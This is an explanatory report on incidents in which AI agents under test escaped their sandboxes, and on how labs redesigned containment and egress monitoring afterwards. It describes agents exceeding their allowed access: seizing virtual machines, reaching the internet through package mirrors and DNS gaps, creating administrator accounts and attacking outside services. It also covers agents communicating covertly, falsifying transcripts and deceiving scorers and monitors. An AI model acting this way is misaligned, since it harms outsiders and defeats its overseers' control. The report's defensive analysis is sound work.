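Each run should have its own credential, which expires when the run ends, and its own storage, which no later run can read. Separate credentials let staff trace a request to the run that made it, but they don't stop agents from communicating, as OpenAI found after it removed the shared credential in July. Separate storage stops agents from communicating and from picking up what earlier runs left behind.

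OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges (permissions an account holds all the time). Anthropic also retired some shared internal services and now requires the rest to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

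Runs that are otherwise isolated may still share a physical machine. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which OpenAI placed agents in separate virtual machines on shared hardware, with no network communication and no shared writable files. OpenAI asked the agents to exchange predetermined test information, and they did so through the effects each virtual machine had on the hardware, which is a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

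Most of the channels OpenAI found were slow and hard to use. In most of the tests, the researchers told the agents where to look or gave them a scheme for encoding messages, although in one they supplied only a broad list of weaknesses. The experiment therefore shows only what agents can do with help. A laboratory could give each of its riskiest runs a separate physical machine, but shared storage deserves attention first, because agents used it in July without being asked.

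### Close the indirect paths

One incident shows how much containment depends on the services a sandbox can contact. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection even though the agent controlled the machine, but the agent then reached the internet through the package mirror.

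To find such paths, the laboratory can list every service that the sandbox may contact, then everything those services may contact, and so on until nothing new appears. It can then cut each service's onward connections, confine the service as strictly as the agent, or remove it. OpenAI is doing a version of this by isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk workloads use, and by closing alternative routes through cloud infrastructure and private network links.

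The list will soon be out of date, though. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks, none of which seemed relevant to security at the time. It is therefore developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly.

AISI had already tried something similar. In a case study published on 7 July, it used frontier models, the most capable available, to search its research platform for misconfigurations. Its own incident began less than three weeks later, but such a search would not have helped, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. A laboratory also needs someone to question settings that are working as intended.

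### Two layers that the agent cannot alter

Anthropic says that its July disclosures revealed a reliance on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else prevented the agent from reaching the internet.

OpenAI's new design restricts network access for high-risk workloads at the sandbox and, independently, in the infrastructure of the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to keep workloads, and any services they take over, from changing their own network boundaries or creating new routes out. The aim is to prevent any single compromise from being enough to reach the internet. The event of 9 July supports putting the rules where the agent can't change them, since the outbound block remained in place after the loss of the virtual machine.

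The two layers also have to be independent in practice. A separate firewall on the surrounding network would have stopped traffic from the mislabelled sandboxes in *Sandman*, but not if it took its settings from the same software that had failed to install the block.

A second layer doesn't help with destinations that both layers allow. OpenAI's mirror was an approved service, so another firewall with the same exception would have let the agents through. Both layers can also be built on the same mistaken assumption, such as that name lookups are harmless. So it makes sense to remove unnecessary services before adding the second layer.

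### Checks before a run

Anthropic asks testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. The check should run from inside the sandbox, on each machine the agent might take over, and should try name lookups and uploads as well as opening a web page. If any attempt that should be blocked succeeds, the evaluation doesn't start.

Anthropic also asks testers to let the model try to break out before the real test. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then attempts an escape. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it. These precautions are wise because Claude Mythos Preview publicised its escape method after a similar test.

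A failed escape attempt is only modest evidence that the sandbox is secure. More than a thousand of OpenAI's agents shared what they learned over several days, and a single supervised attempt doesn't reproduce those conditions. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Benchmarks don't provide the missing evidence either. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, published in March, measures whether agents can break out of containers, not what they can reach over the network.

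Irregular's engineers checked their fictional names but missed one that matched a real domain. A program could compare every name in an exercise with real domains shortly before each run, which would also catch names registered after the designers chose them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has reserved endings such as ".test" and ".example" since 1999, so no real company can have a site there. But an agent may recognise these endings and realise that the exercise is artificial. A laboratory that wants a more realistic name can register the domain itself.

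Package names need the opposite check, since an unregistered name can be as dangerous as one that belongs to a stranger. Mythos 5 was able to publish its package because the name in the fictional company's documents was still free on PyPI.

Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It also wants the boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because if someone leaves a connection open, the claim becomes false but the instruction still applies.

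A clear statement of scope prevented most of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, and OpenAI reports an even larger effect in preliminary experiments on ExploitGym. When it ran the models with the system prompt and surrounding software from its Codex product, their tendency to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so it isn't clear how much the wording contributed. Agents sometimes ignore such statements, so the network rules are still necessary.

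OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These 22% of tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route.

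Broken tasks are common enough to make these checks worthwhile. Anthropic reviewed its training environments this spring and flagged over 10% of them for problems including broken tasks and misconfigurations. But some of the 198 tasks may be too hard for current models, and a lab would want to keep those.

### Who checks the outside testers?

Anthropic had been strengthening its security since April. It admits this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices described above, and says it follows them internally too.

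A commitment is weaker than an audit because Irregular and Anthropic could both have promised an offline test in good faith while misunderstanding what the other was providing. In an audit, the developer would run its own probe inside the supplier's environment before testing and see the supplier's network logs afterwards. The two companies would also need to write down what "no internet access" means, including whether it covers the practice targets as well as the agent's own machine. Sharing the results of one audit could also have protected Irregular's other customers.

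Since Irregular's promised white paper doesn't appear to be out, the most specific public rules for outside testers come from a customer.

In October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency led the release of voluntary guidance that urges developers to harden their sandboxes and recommends independent testing. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

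On 12 October, AISI published its view of the practices that frontier developers most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes this as technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. AISI has relevant experience because it made one of the mistakes itself.

### Do closed tests understate what a model can do?

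The main objection to restricting access is that real attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation and look up known weaknesses. If a laboratory blocks this access and the model fails, it may wrongly conclude that the model is safe to release. This concern is reasonable, and it is why AISI gave its agents open access.

However, open access can make a model look more capable than it is, as it did when agents copied published fixes in the programming tests Cursor audited. Laboratories therefore can't assume a test with internet access gives the more accurate score.

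Much of what an attacker gets from the internet can be provided offline. A laboratory can install many tools, copy documentation and vulnerability databases, and build imitation services inside the cyber range. AISI is adding fine-grained network controls to its ranges to limit what agents can reach while keeping the ranges realistic.

Full simulation, which AISI used to test GPT-6 Astra, goes further and puts no outsider at risk. It works for studying what an agent would try to do, but is much less suitable for measuring whether an attack would succeed, because the simulator generates plausible results without checking whether a real server has the flaw. The realism of AISI's simulation was also limited, since Astra usually recognised that its tool results were fabricated.

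The best approach seems to be a mixture of real software inside the range, fixed copies of reference material, and simulation of anything that involves other people. None of the three organisations appears to have published results from the same cyber test with and without internet access, so nobody outside them knows how much a closed test understates ability. A laboratory could estimate this from its record of refused requests. If agents often fail soon after the sandbox refuses them a legitimate tool, staff can add the tool, rerun the test and see how much the score rises.

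A few tests may require a live connection. Because a mistake in those tests can affect people outside the laboratory, the laboratory should have to show that it can stop a run in time.

### Did the fixes hold?

By autumn, all three organisations had changed how they run these tests.

| Organisation | Outside access | Other changes | State of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No live internet in frontier training | Virtual machines and two layers of network control for high-risk workloads | Paused again on 20 September, resumed on 1 October |
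| AISI | Teams must justify it, and cyber ranges get finer controls | Checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route | Most testing resumed by 1 October |
| Anthropic | None by default in cyber tests, except to the model's API | Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber sandboxes | Cyber tests running by 31 August, some high-risk training still paused |

AISI described its work in October as a first phase, completed with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. The same kind of mistake caused the incidents at Irregular.

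OpenAI's fixes faced the hardest test, and the first round failed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It also paused some training for two weeks. On 18 August it announced stronger isolation, which it said came at great cost and delay to its research.

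According to 机器之心, an internal research model reached the outside world again on 20 September. It was doing an ordinary search task, identifying a person from clues in a blog. When its search was blocked, it used a gap in the filtering of DNS lookups to contact an outside chatbot. A laboratory that applies its strictest rules only to hacking tests would have missed this case, because nobody had asked the model to test the network's defences.

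Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since its August changes, and concludes that those changes were insufficient. That conclusion is hard to dispute, because if no single failure was supposed to allow internet access, a gap in one filter should not have been enough. Either this workload had no second layer of protection, or the second layer had the same gap. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

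In addition to the September incident, Kahn reports that Transluce AI, an independent research group, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when his article appeared.

OpenAI stopped running its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.

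OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that its red-teaming agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated across isolated tasks. The testing used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to 机器之心. It is much better for OpenAI to learn of these weaknesses from its own tests than from a victim, but the results suggest that a strong enough model can still escape an environment that engineers have tried hard to close.

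The October design is more likely than the August one to contain agents because it removes the need for an outside connection. Agents got out through the web cache in May, the package mirror in July and the DNS service in September, all of which were there because tasks needed something from outside. In an offline environment, a DNS service can answer from a fixed list without connecting to the outside, so a gap in its filter would not give agents a way out.

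As of early December, no later escape from OpenAI's training environment appears to have been publicly reported. However, only two months have passed, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident.

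## What should egress monitoring watch, and how fast must it act?

On 20 September, when a research model at OpenAI sent a question to an outside chatbot, the company's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The work still continued for about two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards. That was far better than in July, when agents had been online for 11 days before an alert led to a stop. But most of the September delay came after a person knew about the incident, so a better detector would hardly have shortened it.

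Egress monitoring means recording what leaves a test environment and looking for signs that an agent has found a way out or is searching for one. A laboratory can use several sources of evidence, but each is incomplete.

| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations and volumes | A connection that the test did not need, or an unusual amount of data | Short messages, and misuse of an approved service |
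| Name lookups | An attempt to reach an outside name, even if the firewall refuses the connection | Connections that another service makes for the agent |
| Writes to shared services | Agents leaving material where others can find it | What the material is for |
| Changes to accounts and permissions | An agent gaining powers that nobody gave it | Agents that need no extra powers |
| Sensors on the host machine | An agent breaking out of its container | Anything that happens after the agent controls the sensor |
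| Decoys | Contact with something that no legitimate run would touch | Agents that never come across the decoy |
| Models that read transcripts and reasoning | What the agent was trying to do | Plans that the agent does not write down, or describes misleadingly |

### Traffic, accounts and machines

Network records are easiest to interpret when a test needs little from outside. A single lookup of a public domain name should trigger an alarm in an offline test, but agents with open internet access, as in AISI's July test, may look up thousands of names for legitimate reasons.

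Approved connections need monitoring too, since OpenAI's package mirror was one of them. OpenAI now checks such connections for signs of intrusion, stolen data leaving and unusual traffic volumes. Volume is probably the weakest check, because agents routinely download large packages and an alarm threshold high enough to allow those downloads won't be triggered by something as small as a password.

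Agents need to read from a package mirror but rarely need to write to it, so an operator can treat writes as suspicious. OpenAI's agents first wrote a file to its mirror on 20 April, 82 days before they first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers. Counting writes isn't enough, though, because unauthorised communication can become more serious without becoming more frequent. When OpenAI reviewed a training run behind its research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data they weren't meant to share, had risen sharply.

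Changes to accounts and permissions are rarer and harder to explain away. On 26 June agents created two administrator accounts on the mirror within nine minutes of each other, but responders did not find an unauthorised account until 5 July. On 19 July agents set up public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed some of its internal research systems to the internet. The next day responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A hacking test has no reason to create an administrator on the service that supplies its packages, so an alarm for new administrator accounts there would rarely be false. It would have missed the message board, because agents could use the board with their existing permissions.

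Host sensors detect an agent that is breaking out of its container or taking over the machine underneath. OpenAI is installing more of them. On 9 July, two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, which is the kind of activity these sensors are meant to detect. An agent with that control may also be able to switch off a sensor on the same machine. The sensor should therefore send its records off the machine as it makes them, and staff should treat it as an alarm if a sensor suddenly stops sending records.

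### Decoys

A decoy, such as a fake credential or an unused server, looks useful to an intruder but has no legitimate use, so contact with it is much stronger evidence of an intrusion than an odd connection is. OpenAI is adding decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires", along with automated probes that regularly check whether its controls still work.

Decoys are harder to place in hacking tests, because an agent told to search a practice network for passwords will rightly try any fake password it finds there. The decoy has to sit somewhere out of bounds for the test, such as the cloud account that supports it. A fake credential among the secrets that agents read in OpenAI's cloud on 19 July would have raised an alarm that clearly meant an agent had gone out of bounds. If each run has a different fake credential, staff can also tell which run leaked it, even when another agent uses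 it.

An untouched decoy is weak evidence that an agent won't attack other targets. GPT-6 Astra left the decoy service alone in OpenAI's hacking tests but often attacked outside software projects in AISI's simulations, so decoys in the test infrastructure would probably miss such attacks.

### Models that read transcripts

Traffic and account records show what happened but seldom why. A laboratory needs the transcripts to learn why, and they are so long that other models must read most of them.

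OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. The first layer is activation probes, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. The next three are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. In August, OpenAI said that its probes ran on every token the model produced and passed possible concerns to investigators that used more computing power and examined the agent's actions, available reasoning and full sequence of activity. It said the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

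OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover the July runs. The company now monitors all use of its frontier models in research, 日本時事新聞 reports.

Egress monitoring should check sequences of actions as well as single ones. Signing up for an email account is harmless in itself, but it was one of the steps by which Mythos 5 published malware. OpenAI had the same problem when some of its staff began using a model built for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring some access.

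An agent's reasoning can also mislead the model monitoring it. For example, Anthropic's new monitors accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise so that it can check each action against the permitted targets instead of relying on the agent's description of them. The monitor should continuously watch the agent's thinking, actions and network activity, and if the run goes out of scope, it should end the exercise and alert a person.

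In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even when the task didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove this and another bad habit. The model seems to have been writing for whoever graded its work, but a monitor would read the same notes.

Using a monitor during training can also teach the agent to evade it. If a run earns no reward when the monitor flags it, training will favour runs that the monitor doesn't flag, including those in which the agent misbehaved without writing about it. Anthropic tries to keep models' reasoning out of the reward for this reason, but discovered this spring that a fraction of its runs had trained on that reasoning by accident. It also modified its new monitor before using it in training, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade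 it. A laboratory can use a monitor more freely in a test, as long as the results don't go back into training.

### Records that the agent cannot alter

Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts of agents' runs and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both may be true, because a laboratory can keep more than one record of the same run. But OpenAI can vouch only for the attempts it noticed, and rereading the transcript won't reveal the others. A laboratory needs a second record that the agent could not change.

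The network is a good place to record an agent's activity, because the agent's traffic has to pass through equipment outside its sandbox. A firewall can log the time, size and destination of each connection and send the logs to storage that nothing in the test environment can write to. Records kept closer to the agent are less reliable. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents could have altered or deleted many of the records on the systems they had taken over.

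If the firewall log and the agent's transcript are kept separately, staff can compare them. If the firewall logged a connection but the transcript shows no command that could have caused it, one of the records is wrong or incomplete. A program can search for such mismatches without analyzing what the agent was planning. It must match each connection to the run that made it, though, which the shared credential on OpenAI's mirror would have made difficult.

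A laboratory can log only the traffic that crosses its own network. OpenAI could have logged its agents' requests to the container they took over at Modal, a cloud company, but not what the container then sent to Hugging Face. Encryption can also hide the contents of a connection, unless the laboratory routes it through a proxy that decrypts it.

### How many false alarms would a good monitor raise?

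Harmful runs are so rare that even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had got into real outside systems. Across those runs, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch about six harmful runs and raise about 1,410 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 250 would be real. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% instead, it would raise about 14 false alarms, and more than a quarter of its alarms would be real.

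Combining two signals can give a similar improvement without a better detector. The table assumes that each signal catches 95% of harmful runs and that their misses are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful runs caught, out of 6 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal that wrongly flags 1% | 5.7 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| One signal that wrongly flags 0.01% | 5.7 | 14 | 29% |
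| Either of two 1% signals | 6.0 | 2,806 | 0.2% |
| Both of two 1% signals, with unrelated errors | 5.4 | 14 | 28% |
| Both of two 1% signals, where a fifth of one's false alarms also set off the other | 5.4 | 282 | 2% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 20, so it matters whether the signals go wrong for the same reasons. In a hacking test, the assigned work can cause both a burst of network scanning and a suspicious-looking transcript, so those two signals often go wrong together. A better pair would be a refused connection in the firewall log and a reviewing model's finding that the agent meant to leave the permitted network.

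A few signals should raise an alarm by themselves. If an agent touches a decoy or an offline test reaches a public address, there is little left to confirm, and waiting for a second signal would delay the response.

Laboratories can also save money by applying signals in sequence, as OpenAI does. If a cheap first stage flags 1% of runs, the expensive second stage reads about 1,416 transcripts instead of 141,006. If the second stage then wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff see 14 false alarms. However, a harmful run that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the first stage should flag too many runs rather than too few.

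A monitor that judges each action separately must have a much lower false alarm rate per action than per run. Mythos 5 took about 1,400 actions before it published its package on PyPI. In runs of that length, a monitor could keep false alarms to 1% of runs only if it flagged at most one harmless action in 140,000. To keep them to 0.01% of runs, it could flag at most one in 14 million.

If a person needs half an hour to dismiss each false alarm, the 1% monitor would take up 705 hours of staff time, or nearly 18 working weeks, and the 0.01% monitor about seven hours. If the runs were spread evenly over 100 days, the first monitor would page someone roughly every hour and 40 minutes, day and night, and the second about once a week. Either way, somebody has to be on call at all hours, which takes at least five people if each works a normal week. A small evaluator may not be able to afford that,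 which is a good reason to let software stop a run without waiting for a person.

People who see mostly false alarms may also start dismissing real ones. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags on its training environments, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. Those flags concerned badly built tasks, not agents leaving a sandbox, but reviewers would probably be more tempted to dismiss alarms if 249 out of 250 were false.

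Reading only a sample of transcripts would avoid most of this work, but it is a poor way to catch rare events. A laboratory that read a random tenth of those 141,006 runs would have had a 53% chance of missing all six harmful ones. Anthropic says it generally sampled transcripts from its evaluations before July, although it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time.

A monitor's accuracy is also hard to measure. A monitor that caught all six known cases could still be missing almost 40% of such runs, at 95% confidence. That estimate is optimistic, because four of the six cases came from the same exercise and resembled one another. Showing that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than 0.01% of harmless runs requires testing it on about 30,000 of them without a false alarm.

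### Which traffic should wait for approval?

A monitor can record traffic and let it pass, or hold it until somebody decides whether to release it. Holding everything would be unworkable across thousands of runs, but if the monitor only records traffic, an agent's email arrives before anyone reviews it. Whether to hold traffic should depend on whether a mistake would affect outsiders and whether anyone could undo it.

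By that standard, a laboratory only needs to record attacks inside the practice network, which are the assigned work, and downloads from fixed copies of packages or documents. It should hold changes to the accounts and services that support the test, and anything that writes to the outside world, such as emails, uploads, account registrations and published software. If a test needs to read from the live internet, the laboratory can record visits to sites it has already approved and hold the first request to a new one.

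Holding an action works only if there is a default for when nobody answers. OpenAI's Codex has an auto-review mode in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested. A capability test usually has no user watching, so the default should be to refuse.

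Anthropic has gone further than holding by building a classifier, a small detection model, that looks for agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape or unexpectedly get internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

Ending a run automatically costs little, even when the alarm is false. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would end about 1,410 harmless runs out of 141,006, and the laboratory could repeat them for around 1% of its computing budget. Having people investigate 1,410 alarms would cost far more, so a monitor that stops runs automatically can be much less accurate than one that pages staff. The laboratory does have to repeat the stopped runs, because the monitor may tend to interrupt agents that are making unusual progress, and leaving those runs out would then make the model look weaker than it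 is.

### From an alarm to a stop

OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If the monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research workload that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds once somebody decides to stop it. The system cuts off the model where it runs, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop command. 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35 seconds to a temporarily stored copy of each workload's permission to run, and reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the models stop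 producing output. This is sensible, because an agent or an accident that disabled the system would stop the agents too.

Halting a model does not halt the programs it has already started. In July, agents left programs behind to report on the grading software after the agents had finished, and their script on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds. Besides halting the model, responders have to shut down the containers and cut their connections, as AISI did when it isolated its machines.

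Thirty-five seconds is about 1% of a process that can take an hour. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows how much agents did in less than that.

| Date | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | First file written to an outside site | A working relay on that site | 49 minutes |
| 26 June | Administrator access to the package mirror | A new administrator account | 13 minutes |
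| 11 July | Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials | The credentials are on the message board | 26 minutes |

If the alarm had come at the start of the step, an hour's delay would have been too long in each case. An earlier alarm could have helped, since the agents had already been online for three days by 11 July. But a laboratory can't count on an earlier alarm, so in the most serious cases its systems should respond without waiting for a person. In August OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answered a page. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, when monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet, OpenAI's systems automatically stopped the work and paged security staff.

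The September incident shows why OpenAI needed the change. A person was looking at the problem about 18 minutes after it began, so under the pausing rule the work should have stopped within about 50 minutes. Stopping it took roughly three times as long. The failed kill switch that TechSpot reported may explain some of the delay.

AISI ended its runs within an hour of its July alert, but the alert came about three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI has since added real-time monitoring, which should therefore help more than stopping runs faster would.

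### Would OpenAI's new monitor have caught the July attack?

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it had deployed by late August would have caught the initial activity in July and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's servers about 76 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. Even if the monitor had taken two days to react, the team would have had more than a day's warning. The agents also wrote openly about the message board and about their attempts to deceive the scorer.

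The best evidence for the claim comes from September, when OpenAI's monitoring detected unauthorised contact within 15 minutes in an incident the company hadn't chosen as a test.

The July comparison is weaker evidence, because a monitor will do well on the incident that shaped it. The October description of OpenAI's monitoring lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The audits and red-teaming should be better evidence of how the monitoring would handle something new.

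OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with its claim, and a monitor that flagged every hacking run would have paged someone on 8 July too. OpenAI says the filters in its released products would have flagged the models' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. That is unsurprising because the test requires hacking, and it doesn't show that the filters could tell an attack on the practice target from an attack on Hugging Face.

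Paging on-call staff early on 10 July, more than a day before the breach, might not have protected everyone, because by then agents had already been running commands in a Modal customer's container for most of a day and storing files in a stranger's account. Someone would also have had to stop the run, which on-call staff decided against on 27 June. The new rule on pausing may therefore be as important as the new monitor.

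The claim is probably true of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, but it is less reassuring about newer ones. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is reportedly harder to read than that of earlier models, which would give the same monitor less usable evidence. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now assesses how easy a model is to monitor, during training and before release. A model is easier to monitor if, for example, it writes down its intention to cheat. If a new model does badly on that assessment, a laboratory should rely more on firewall logs, account records and decoys, which don't depend on the agent's written reasoning.
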